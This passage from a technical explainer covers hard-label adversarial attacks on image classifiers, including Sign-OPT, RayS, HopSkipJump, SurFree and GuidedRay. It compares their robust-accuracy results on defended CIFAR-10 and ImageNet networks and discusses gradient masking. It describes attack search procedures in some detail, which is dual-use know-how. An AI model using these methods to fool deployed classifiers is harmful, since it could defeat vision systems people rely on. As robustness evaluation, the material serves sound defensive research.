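$$\frac{\sqrt{q}\;\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left((d+1)/2\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

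where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation is the same as the one for HopSkipJump's probes. With 200 queries the cosine is 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet.

Sign-OPT loses a modest amount of precision by keeping only signs, although Ma and colleagues attribute its inefficiency to that loss. Measuring all 200 distances exactly would raise the cosine on CIFAR-10 only from 0.20 to about 0.26, because 200 directions cover so little of a 3,072-dimensional space. OPT's 20 exact measurements give about 0.08. To match Sign-OPT, OPT would need about 127 measurements at ten queries each, or 1,270 queries, which is 6.4 times as many as Sign-OPT uses. This agrees well with the five- to tenfold saving that Cheng and colleagues measured in 2019.

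The Sign-OPT paper also tested SVM-OPT, a more elaborate method that uses the same answers to look for a vector that agrees with all 200 recorded signs. SVM-OPT performed about as well as simple averaging. The paper's convergence proof has a practical gap because its error bound includes a term proportional to d/√q that does not shrink however many steps the attacker takes.

In the ℓ2 norm, Sign-OPT's average perturbation on a small standard CIFAR-10 network with 82.5% accuracy was 0.26 after 4,000 queries and 0.13 after 12,000, compared with 0.77 and 0.33 for OPT. HopSkipJump made slightly faster progress than Sign-OPT early on, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended at a slightly smaller perturbation. One would expect this near tie from the two cosine formulas.

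In the 2019 experiments, Sign-OPT also beat the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with a distortion of 0.13 against 0.25. That comparison probably overstates Sign-OPT's advantage. A year earlier, Cheng and colleagues had tuned the white-box attack separately for each image and obtained an average distortion of 0.10 on a network with the same architecture and accuracy.

### How RayS searches

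RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) attacks under the ℓ∞ norm without estimating gradients. Under this norm, the permitted images form a box around the original. Earlier experiments had found that PGD's perturbations mostly end at the corners of this box, where every colour value has changed by the full ε. RayS therefore considers only directions that point to corners. Each entry of the direction v is +1 or −1, so a move of length r raises or lowers every colour value by exactly r, except for values that reach the end of the valid range.

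A CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 such directions, far too many to try. The attacker starts with the direction that raises every value. They flip all the signs at once in the first round, each half in turn in the second, and each quarter in turn in the third. The number of blocks keeps doubling until every block holds a single value. The attacker keeps a flip if it shortens the boundary distance and undoes it otherwise. Starting with large blocks helps because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so the same change tends to suit all of them.

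Most flips do not help, and RayS rejects each of these with a single query. Before measuring a new direction, the attacker takes the shortest distance found so far and submits the image at that distance along the new direction. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away in this direction (unless the line crosses it more than once), and the attacker moves on to the next flip.

If the label is wrong, the attacker runs a binary search between the original and the submitted image. (The pseudocode in the RayS paper seems to have the two branches of this search swapped, since a correctly labelled midpoint should send the attacker outward, not inward.)

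Sign-OPT makes the same one-query check but combines 200 results before each update. RayS acts on each result immediately and keeps only changes that the network's labels have confirmed.

### How far a budget reaches

Round k of RayS tries 2^(k−1) flips, each costing at least one query. Nine rounds take

$$1+2+4+\dots+256 = 511$$

queries, and a tenth would bring the total to 1,023. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore completes about nine rounds. The other 489 queries go on binary searches and part of the tenth round. If a binary search takes ten queries, they would cover at most 48 of them.

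The ninth round divides the image into 256 blocks, each holding 12 values on CIFAR-10 and 588 on ImageNet. If the computer stores the image one colour at a time and row by row, as is common, these blocks are strips rather than squares. A CIFAR-10 block covers less than half of one row in one colour, while an ImageNet block covers about two and a half rows.

Reaching single values takes longer. On CIFAR-10 the attacker has tried every value individually after 7,167 flips. On ImageNet this takes more than 400,000.

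A standard network often fails much sooner. *GuidedRay* tests RayS on a standard ImageNet network with ε = 0.03, where 1,000 queries broke 67.6% of images. At that point, the attack was still using blocks of several hundred values. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a tighter limit of ε = 0.01, 1,000 queries broke 23.0% of images and 5,000 broke 54.1%.

### Results on a standard network

Chen and Gu compared the attacks on a small standard CIFAR-10 network with seven layers and 82.5% accuracy. They used 1,000 correctly classified images, an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of ε = 0.031, and up to 10,000 queries per image.

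| Attack | Attack success rate | Median queries, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0% | 1,531 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 1,649 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 714 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 344 |

PGD succeeded on every image. HopSkipJump and RayS came within 0.3 percentage points of it, so with 10,000 queries either attack would lead to the same conclusion about this network. RayS was about twice as fast, with a median of 344 queries. By then it had reached at most its ninth round, so half of the images were misclassified under patterns made of blocks of 12 or more values. The medians for OPT and Sign-OPT are less informative because they exclude the images on which those attacks failed, which were presumably harder.

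### Results on two robust networks

In the same paper, Chen and Gu tested five adversarially trained or otherwise defended CIFAR-10 networks, all with the WideResNet architecture. Two use well-established defences: the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES, a variant with separate terms for accuracy on ordinary images and for keeping predictions stable under perturbation. Chen and Gu raised the budget to 40,000 queries and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images at ε = 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy.

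| Attack | What the attacker sees | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| RayS | labels | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Square Attack | class scores | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| SignHunter | class scores | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | weights | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss, 100 steps | weights | 51.5% | 55.3% |

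On the adversarially trained network, RayS came within 3.4 points of PGD's robust accuracy, while HopSkipJump was 26.2 points away and Sign-OPT 34.5. On TRADES, PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss gave the lowest robust accuracy, and RayS was 2.0 points above it. Square Attack, which uses the class scores, lowered robust accuracy only 1.3 points further than RayS on one network and 1.2 on the other.

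Dividing by clean accuracy gives attack success rates that are easier to compare with those for the standard network. On the adversarially trained network, these rates are about 3% for Sign-OPT, 12% for HopSkipJump, 38% for RayS and 42% for PGD. HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.7% of images on the standard network with a quarter of the queries. The two networks also differ in size and architecture, so adversarial training may not account for all of the difference. The comparison between attacks is much more reliable, because the task was the same for every attack on a given network. The gap between HopSkipJump and RayS was 0.1 points on the standard network and 22.8 points on the adversarially trained one.

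HopSkipJump ranks the two defences in the opposite order from RayS and PGD. Under HopSkipJump, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is 5.2 points higher than that of TRADES. TRADES is ahead by 3.3 points under RayS and by 5.7 under PGD. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the RayS difference alone would not settle which defence is stronger. But PGD and the score-based attacks also put TRADES ahead, so HopSkipJump probably ranks the weaker defence first.

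### Why the attacks differ so much

Chen and Gu also report the average ℓ∞ distance at which each attack found the boundary, including distances greater than ε. On the adversarially trained network, the average was 0.202 for Sign-OPT, 0.060 for HopSkipJump and 0.038 for RayS. On the TRADES network, the averages were 0.196, 0.064 and 0.040.

HopSkipJump's distances were thus about 1.6 times those of RayS. If this ratio held for every image, HopSkipJump would succeed within the limit of 0.031 only on images that RayS could break with a perturbation of about 0.020 or less. Images that RayS broke at distances between 0.020 and 0.031 would count as robust against HopSkipJump.

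The same inefficiency does not visibly hurt an attack on a standard network. In the HopSkipJump experiments on a standard ResNet, the median perturbation after 20,000 queries was 0.005, and a perturbation six times as large would still be within the 0.031 limit. Success rates on standard networks at this limit are therefore a poor guide to which attack to use on a robust one.

Sign-OPT failed for a more specific reason. It minimises ℓ2 distance, which does not stop a few colour values from changing by more than the ℓ∞ limit. Chen and Gu note that it was designed for the ℓ2 norm and that their ℓ∞ test does not contradict the good results in the original paper.

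By a rough calculation, Sign-OPT's perturbations can be only about a quarter as long as those of RayS if its directions keep the shape of the random vectors that go into them. Among 3,072 values drawn from a bell curve, the largest is typically about 3.7 times the root-mean-square size, so a perturbation of this shape can have an ℓ2 length of only about 0.46 before one value exceeds the limit of 0.031. A RayS perturbation changes every value by the same amount and can have a length of 1.72 within the same limit.

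We can check this explanation against results on the standard networks. Sign-OPT broke 90% of images in ℓ2, with ε = 0.5, after 8,000 queries on a small network with 82.5% accuracy. It broke 60.1% in ℓ∞ with 10,000 queries on a similar network with the same accuracy.

HopSkipJump has an ℓ∞ version that changes every value by the same amount, so the shape of the perturbation cannot explain its result. A more likely reason is that it gets many of the signs wrong. With 40,000 queries it can make about 68 moves on CIFAR-10, and the last moves use over 800 probes each. On a flat boundary, that many probes give an expected cosine of 0.38 between the estimated and true gradients. If all entries of the true gradient are of similar size, about one-third of the colour values then move the wrong way. RayS checks its signs against the network's labels block by block, and eventually value by value.

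### Why the RayS curves level off

Robust accuracy under RayS stopped falling after around 10,000 iterations on all five robust networks, and the average boundary distance leveled off at about the same point. Quadrupling the budget had almost no further effect.

One simple explanation is that after 7,167 flips the attacker has tried every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image individually and has no smaller change left to try. The remaining queries allow about ten more passes over the same values. Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the basic version of their search, which always flips one value at a time, ends in a direction that no single flip can improve. Flipping two or more values together might still shorten the distance, but RayS does not test such combinations once its blocks have shrunk to single values.

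A level curve therefore means that RayS has stopped finding new adversarial images, though the network may still have some that it missed. RayS did miss some on the adversarially trained network, where PGD lowered accuracy to 50.6% and RayS only to 54.0%.

### Ray search since RayS

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to Sign-OPT to try to get more out of each gradient estimate. Momentum is a standard way to speed up optimisation by carrying over part of the earlier movement. The paper's attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a current direction and a running record of past turns. It blends the two into a direction slightly ahead of the current one and estimates the gradient there. To do so, it first computes Sign-OPT's average of signed random vectors, then measures the boundary distance once more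 along that average to find how steeply the distance changes.

For an idealised form of the algorithm, Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining error after T iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the boundary distance is a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) function of v. Because lengthening v doesn't change the distance, this assumption can hold exactly only if the boundary is equally far away in every direction. The result is therefore better read as a reason to expect momentum to help than as a guarantee for real networks.

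ARS-OPT's measured benefit over Sign-OPT on standard ImageNet networks is mixed. After 10,000 queries of an untargeted ℓ2 attack on a Swin Transformer, the mean perturbation was 7.21 for ARS-OPT and 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did worse, with a mean of 9.30 against 8.79. Much of the improvement over Sign-OPT came from searching a smaller space. A version that draws its random vectors from a space of 9,408 dimensions, instead of the full image, reached means of 3.99 on the Swin Transformer and 3.92 on Inception-v4.

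Xu and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network and one defended with MIMIR, a recent method near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. They present the results as curves and state that their methods performed best. Those methods include both ARS-OPT and a variant that uses gradients from other networks, so the claim does not show how much momentum alone achieves against a robust network. The experiments also use ℓ2 perturbations, which makes the results hard to compare with the RayS figures.

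*GuidedRay*, from September 2026, builds on RayS and gives figures for robust networks. It is mainly a targeted attack, which seeks one particular wrong label. RayS starts badly on this task because raising or lowering every colour value seldom produces that label. GuidedRay instead starts from an image of the target class. The attacker randomly adds noise to it, rotates it, crops it or shifts its colours, then records whether each colour value in the altered image is higher or lower than in the original. These signs form a candidate direction, and one query tests whether a point along it has the target label. The attacker passes the first direction that succeeds to the RayS search.

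The standard and robust networks are all ResNet-50s, and the experiments use ε = 0.03 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table lists targeted success rates and includes BounceAttack, a 2024 method that starts from an image of the target class and moves it closer to the original.

| Attack | Standard, 500 queries | Standard, 5,000 queries | Adversarial training, 500 queries | Adversarial training, 5,000 queries | TRADES, 5,000 queries |
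|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.1% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 51.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| BounceAttack | 3.7% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 81.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

BounceAttack performed much better than HopSkipJump on the standard network, but the two performed almost equally on both robust networks. On the adversarially trained network, ten times as many queries barely improved either attack but tripled GuidedRay's success rate. A researcher who saw only HopSkipJump's results might have concluded that a success rate of about 1% was the highest possible.

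The GuidedRay experiments include no white-box attack on these networks, but the earlier PGD result allows a rough estimate of how often a targeted attack could succeed. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is about as robust as the WideResNet, an attacker can push about 42% of images into at least one of the nine wrong classes. A randomly chosen target class is then reachable for between 4.7% (42/9) and 42% of images. GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7%, so it may have found nearly every possible success or only a small fraction of them.

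## Three defences that looked stronger to white-box attacks than to RayS

In Chen and Gu's 2020 experiments, PGD found slightly more adversarial images than RayS on the adversarially trained network and on TRADES. On the other three defended networks (Sensible Adversarial Training, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation), RayS left robust accuracy 18 to 28 percentage points lower than PGD did. All three defences are variants of adversarial training, and their designers had reported much higher robust accuracy than the original method reaches.

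### How the three methods train

Ordinary adversarial training runs PGD on each training image for a fixed number of steps, even if the network already misclassifies it badly. Sensible Adversarial Training stops PGD once the loss passes a threshold, so the network learns from milder perturbations. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) presents the method as a way to improve both robustness and accuracy on clean images, although most defences trade one for the other.

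Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, generated the attacks used in training without the correct labels. Their method perturbs a batch of images together in one step, moving the network's outputs for the batch as far as possible from its outputs for the clean images. The network then trains on the perturbed images with smoothed labels, which give the correct class about half the probability and spread the rest evenly over the other classes.

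Adversarial Interpolation moves each training image toward another one and also alters the target label. The network trains on the altered image and label.

### Robust accuracy under each attack

The set-up was the same as for the other two robust networks. PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is positive exactly when the network makes an error.

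| Attack | What the attacker sees | Sensible | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 91.9% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 66.6% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| RayS | labels | 42.5% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| SignHunter (cross-entropy) | class scores | 61.9% | 67.3% | 73.6% |
| Square Attack (CW loss) | class scores | 58.2% | 55.3% | 69.0% |
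| PGD, 100 steps (cross-entropy) | weights | 60.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps (CW loss) | weights | 57.9% | 54.8% | 68.9% |

Each attack was run on the same 1,000 images, so each percentage point of difference equals 10 images. RayS succeeded on at least 176 images where PGD failed against the Sensible network, at least 259 against Feature Scattering, and at least 284 against Adversarial Interpolation. HopSkipJump also beat PGD on Adversarial Interpolation, by 4.8 points.

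All three networks appear more robust than TRADES and ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but less robust than both under RayS. They also appear less robust than both under HopSkipJump, even though the robust accuracies it gives are far too high.

Attacking Feature Scattering with the CW loss was enough to reveal part of the problem, without any label-only attack. In Zhang and Wang's own tests, accuracy after 100 steps was 68.6% with the cross-entropy loss but 60.6% with the CW loss. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the two losses gave nearly the same accuracy, 44.8% and 45.4% respectively.

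Zhang and Wang's black-box check could not have detected spoiled gradients, because images made to fool another network are usually a weak attack, and a weak attack leaves accuracy high whether or not the gradients are sound. They attacked other networks with PGD and tested their own network on the resulting images. It classified 89.0% correctly when the images came from a standard network and 81.6% when they came from a second Feature Scattering network. Zhang and Wang took these high figures as evidence that the training had not merely spoiled the gradients.

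### A loss that does not track the boundary

Chen and Gu blame the loss functions. PGD uses the loss to choose between images that the network still classifies correctly, favouring the one with the higher loss. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 on two such images. On one, a single wrong class has 0.39, and on the other, the remaining 0.60 is spread evenly over nine classes. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92 for both, although the first image is almost misclassified and the second is probably much farther from an error. RayS compares points on the decision boundary and keeps the one closer to the original image, so it doesn't need to estimate how close a correctly classified image is to being misclassified.

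The CW loss handles this example well because it compares the correct class with the highest-scoring incorrect class. Chen and Gu say that similar examples exist for the CW loss, but don't give one. The same gap between two scores may close after a small change to one image and a large change to another, so the gap doesn't measure distance in image space.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more specific way the loss can mislead an attack. The CW loss can rise because a wrong class's score rises or because the correct class's score falls. If these require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows the steeper gradient, even when that direction doesn't lead to a misclassification. In the paper's example, the input is a single value that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. The correct class's score falls steeply toward +2, so a gradient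 attack goes there and gets stuck, with the input still correctly classified. The misclassification is at −2, where the wrong class's score rises. An attacker with only labels could find it by querying both ends.

They tested this on the released networks by running 20-step PGD with only half of the CW loss, raising the highest wrong-class score while ignoring the correct class. This caused more misclassifications than the full loss on all three defences, but fewer on an ordinary adversarially trained network, as one would expect from an attack that discards information.

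Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss suggests why. With z for the class scores and p for the probabilities, the formula that Croce and Hein give for it is equivalent to

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each wrong class's score appears in one term, while the correct class's score appears in all of them.

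If a network has learned Feature Scattering's smoothed labels exactly, p_y is about 0.5 and each of the nine other probabilities is about 0.056. The attack then puts nine times as much weight on lowering the correct class's score as on raising any one rival's. This fits Ma and colleagues' other finding that, on the imbalanced networks, PGD with cross-entropy did about as well as PGD that only lowered the correct class's score. Smoothing is a less obvious explanation for Sensible Adversarial Training, whose distinctive feature is early stopping. PGD also overestimated robustness least for that defence.

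### Is it gradient masking?

Gradient masking is the usual suspected cause of such a reversal. In its simplest form, the gradients vanish, are random, or come from a discontinuous function. Chen and Gu's table gives evidence against this simple form. SignHunter and Square Attack compute no gradients through the network, so useless gradients should not hinder them. Yet SignHunter stayed within about 3 points of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack within half a point of PGD with the CW loss. Attacks that used the same loss therefore fell short by similar amounts, whether or not they used gradients.

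Croce and Hein's experiments allow the opposite test, in which the attacker keeps the gradients but uses them differently. The table compares the three defences with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, on all 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The DLR loss is the CW loss divided by another difference between scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. FAB, another white-box attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary.

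| Attack | Sensible | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 5 restarts | 54.80% | 62.03% | 69.36% | 44.56% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss, 5 restarts | 48.41% | 48.96% | 49.40% | 46.03% |
| FAB, 5 restarts | 38.88% | 40.84% | 40.36% | 45.41% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss, each wrong class in turn | 35.93% | 37.29% | 37.54% | 44.28% |
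| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 61.30% | 59.12% | 66.88% | 53.10% |

The three defences' gradients were good enough for a stronger white-box attack. Targeting one wrong class at a time left their accuracy about 12 points lower than the untargeted DLR loss did, compared with a difference of less than 2 points on the ordinary network. FAB is the closest test of Chen and Gu's argument, since it uses gradients but minimises distance. It beat the untargeted DLR attack by 8 to 10 points on the three defences and by 0.6 points on the ordinary network. FAB also treats each wrong class's boundary separately, so minimising distance may not explain all of that improvement.

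The results differ for k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the classifier truly discontinuous. Croce and Hein lowered its accuracy to 20.44% with Square Attack but only to 32.34% with the targeted DLR attack. Croce and colleagues later lowered it to 7.40% with 30 restarts of Square Attack. On the three defences here, Square Attack instead lags by 22 to 29 points.

The local gradients are part of the problem. Ordinary PGD with the cross-entropy loss did 7 to 9 points better on these defences with steps of 2ε than with steps of ε/4. Steps of 2ε move most colour values from one end of the permitted range to the other, and they made the attack slightly worse on the ordinary network. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface so much that a partly random search works better than following the gradient in small steps.

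Chen and Gu's explanation is therefore better supported than the explanation that the gradients are useless, but the two overlap. Ma and colleagues class imbalanced gradients as a new type of gradient masking that the standard checks for obfuscated gradients miss. A gradient attack with a better-chosen loss exposes these networks' weaknesses more thoroughly than RayS does, which contradicts Chen and Gu's suggestion that RayS can expose them where traditional white-box attacks cannot.

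### RayS was too generous as well

AutoAttack, which includes the targeted DLR attack, gives lower figures than RayS on every one of the three networks.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | RayS, 40,000 queries | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 60.1% | 42.5% | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 36.45% |

The comparison is not exact, but the differences are too small to explain gaps of 8 to 10 points. AutoAttack's limit of 8/255 is about 1% larger than Chen and Gu's 0.031, and its figures cover the whole test set, while the RayS figures come from a sample with a margin of error of about 3 points. Both teams used publicly released networks, and *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"* has only one trained CIFAR-10 network to download. The clean accuracies also agree to within sampling error.

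PGD overstated the three defences' robust accuracy by 26, 34 and 39 points relative to AutoAttack. RayS overstated it by 8, 8 and 10 points, roughly 70% to 75% less. AutoAttack's figures may also be somewhat high, since Ma and colleagues report that an ensemble of their attacks beats it on most of the 17 defences they tested. But RobustBench lists no lower figure for any of the three. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard ranks them 88th, 89th and 91st, below the original adversarially trained network at 79th.

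Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy on the images tested, so the label-only attack in Chen and Gu's results cannot have made the networks look weaker on those images than they are. A label-only accuracy below the white-box accuracy proves that the white-box evaluation was too weak, but not how much further a better attack would reduce accuracy.

Passing the check also doesn't show that a white-box figure is accurate. HopSkipJump left the Sensible network at 66.6%, above PGD's 60.1%, so a researcher who had run only those two attacks would have had no sign that the PGD figure was 26 points too high.

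## ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training, compared by the size of the perturbation

Most of the CIFAR-10 comparisons above measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed ε. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how large a perturbation each attack needs. The benchmark runs one white-box attack and one hard-label attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The hard-label attack is SurFree, with 5,000 queries per image. Three of the four people who wrote *RoBIC* had also designed SurFree. The 16 networks tested include ResNet-50s with and without adversarial training, which allows a comparison on the same architecture.

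### How SurFree uses its queries

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use most of their queries to estimate a gradient, and the perturbation does not shrink during those queries. SurFree does not estimate a gradient and instead uses its queries to try more directions.

The attack starts like HopSkipJump, from a noisy image that a binary search brings back to the decision boundary. Each later step takes place in a two-dimensional slice of image space that contains the original image, the current misclassified image and a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. The attacker searches along the circle that has this line as its diameter.

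If the boundary crosses the slice in a straight line, the point on it closest to the original is where a perpendicular from the original meets it. That point lies on the circle, because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The attacker doesn't know where on the circle it is, so they try turning 30°, 20° and 10° to each side. Finding a misclassified image at angle θ shrinks the perturbation from d to d cos θ, a reduction of 13% at 30° and 1.5% at 10°. After a success, the attacker uses binary search to look for the largest angle at which the image is still misclassified. If all six trials fail, the attacker makes the angles 2% smaller and draws a new direction.

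SurFree draws its directions from low-frequency patterns and adapts them to the content of the image. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, this lowered the mean ℓ2 perturbation after 1,000 queries from 17.2 to 10.2. In *SurFree*'s tests, the attack made the fastest progress of the four compared, but QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean perturbations were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. RoBIC's budget of 5,000 queries is therefore past the range in which SurFree was the strongest attack.

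### Half-distortion

RoBIC measures distortion, D, as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation divided by √N, where N is the number of colour values (150,528 for a typical ImageNet input), each on a scale from 0 to 255. A distortion of 1 is a root-mean-square change of one level per value, or an ℓ2 distance of 1.52 on a 0–1 colour scale.

Let η(D) be the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when the attacker may use a distortion of up to D. RoBIC fits an exponential curve to the results:

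$$\eta(D)=\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}$$

The half-distortion is the value of D at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. Setting η(D) = η(0)/2 gives

$$D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

λ describes the whole curve, so nobody has to choose an ε. Clean accuracy η(0) also cancels out. If the curves of two networks both have this shape, the network with the larger half-distortion has the lower attack success rate at every limit, so the ranking cannot reverse as ε changes. Dong and colleagues had found such reversals with some defences.

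However, the exponential shape is an assumption, which implies that each additional unit of distortion fools the network on the same share of the remaining images, starting from the smallest perturbations. A network that resists small changes almost completely and then fails abruptly would not fit this curve. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) uses the same measure of distortion but plots the full curve of success rate against it.

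Clean accuracy can also affect the comparison indirectly. If a network has 60.8% accuracy, only 608 of the 1,000 images can be attacked, and these are probably easier to classify on average than the 779 that a network with 77.9% accuracy classifies correctly.

### The gain from adversarial training

The standard ResNet-50 in the table comes from torchvision, a widely used library of image networks.

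| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Half-distortion, white-box | Half-distortion, SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| Adversarial training | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |
| Robustness gain | – | 25.6 | 3.6 |

Adversarial training made the network about 26 times as robust against the white-box attack but less than four times as robust against SurFree. The larger gain could be as low as 24 or as high as 27, because a half-distortion rounded to 0.10 could be anything from 0.095 to 0.105.

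SurFree's half-distortion for the standard network is slightly larger than the white-box attack's for the robust one. Testing the standard network only with SurFree and the robust one only with the white-box attack would therefore make the two look about equally robust.

The fitted curves also give success rates at a fixed limit. The share of initially correct images that an attack breaks within distortion D is

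$$1-2^{-D/D_{1/2}}$$

A natural limit is about 2.0. Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*, labels an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Mądry's group "ε = 3.0", and RoBIC may have used the same network. If that label refers to the ℓ2 norm on a 0–1 colour scale, the network was trained on distortions up to 2.0. At this limit, the white-box attack would break nearly 100% of images on the standard network and 42% on the robust one, while SurFree would break 39% and 13%, respectively.

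SurFree performs much worse than the white-box attack on both networks. In Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, HopSkipJump performed much worse than PGD only on the robust network. On the standard ImageNet network, SurFree often overestimates the perturbation needed by enough to exceed the limit.

Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 17.1 percentage points, so the robust network is more accurate only when the attacker can use a large enough perturbation. Against the white-box attack, the two fitted accuracy curves cross at a distortion of 0.04. Against SurFree, they cross at 1.4, where both networks are about 55% accurate. If every attacker used SurFree with 5,000 queries and a distortion below 1.4, the standard network would make fewer errors.

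### Why the hard-label gain is smaller

The measured gain depends, as before, on how much the attack overestimates each network's distance. Since the true distances are unknown, take the white-box half-distortion W as the reference for the hard-label half-distortion H, and call H/W the network's inflation. Then

$$\frac{H_{\text{adv}}/H_{\text{std}}}{W_{\text{adv}}/W_{\text{std}}}=\frac{H_{\text{adv}}/W_{\text{adv}}}{H_{\text{std}}/W_{\text{std}}}$$

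The left side is the hard-label gain divided by the white-box gain, and the right side is the robust network's inflation divided by the standard network's. Both sides contain the same four numbers, so the identity holds for any pair of attacks. With RoBIC's figures,

$$\frac{9.88/2.77}{2.56/0.10}=\frac{9.88/2.56}{2.77/0.10}\approx\frac{3.9}{27.7}\approx 0.14$$

SurFree's half-distortion is about 28 times the white-box figure on the standard network but only about 4 times on the robust one, which is why the hard-label gain is smaller. The absolute difference between SurFree and the white-box figure is larger on the robust network, at 7.3 levels compared with 2.7, but the boundary there is so much farther away that this difference is a smaller multiple of the distance.

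The starting point explains part of the difference. Suppose SurFree starts at a distortion of 20 on both networks. It never accepts a larger perturbation, so it can overestimate a true distance of 2.56 by at most a factor of 8, but a distance of 0.10 by up to a factor of 200.

A rough calculation for a flat boundary shows how large this effect could be. Let h be the true distance, D₀ the starting distortion and d the number of colour values. Each random direction captures, on average, an equal share of the part of the boundary's normal that the attacker has not yet found. If the attacker finds the best point in every slice, the distortion after k directions is about

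$$D_k\approx\frac{h}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{h}{D_0}\right)^2+\left(1-\left(\frac{h}{D_0}\right)^2\right)\frac{k}{d-1}}}$$

At ten queries per direction, a budget of 5,000 queries covers 500 of the 150,527 available directions. With RoBIC's white-box figures for h and a start at 20, the attacker ends at 1.7 on the standard network and 18.3 on the robust one. The measured gain is then about 11, although the true gain in this example is 26. With a start at 10, the attacker ends at 1.7 and 9.8, and the measured gain is about 6. A limited budget therefore makes the measured gain much smaller than the true one, even when both networks have flat boundaries.

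SurFree did worse on the standard network than this calculation, with a perturbation of 2.77 instead of 1.7. One possible reason is the curvature of the decision boundary, which Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, found to be much higher on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 than on robust ones.

A better hard-label attack can remove some of the inflation in measured perturbation size. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) keeps SurFree's circular search but replaces the random direction with an estimate of the boundary's normal. On 1,000 images and a standard ResNet-50, CGBA's median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.44 after 5,000 queries, compared with 2.65 for SurFree, and 0.59 after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.97. SurFree's median at 5,000 queries is thus about 4.5 times CGBA's at 20,000.

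CGBA would raise the hard-label gain only if it improved on earlier attacks by less on the robust network than on the standard one. If it lowered RoBIC's figure for the standard network by the same factor of 1.8 at 5,000 queries and left the robust network's figure unchanged, the gain would rise from 3.6 to 6.6. But CGBA probably improves on SurFree on the robust network too, since Reza and colleagues also attacked 200 images on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found that CGBA clearly beat the earlier attacks.

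The white-box attack may also overestimate distances, so the true gain may not be exactly 26. For the true gain to be only 3.6, though, the attack would have to overestimate the robust network's distance by a factor about seven times as large as for the standard network. That seems unlikely for ordinary adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, AutoAttack lowered accuracy only slightly further than PGD had.

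### How much the standard network matters

Both gains depend on which standard network is in the denominator. If another standard network's half-distortion is a times as large under the white-box attack and b times as large under the hard-label attack, the gains are divided by a and b respectively. The ratio between them becomes 0.14 × a/b, which equals 0.14 only if a = b.

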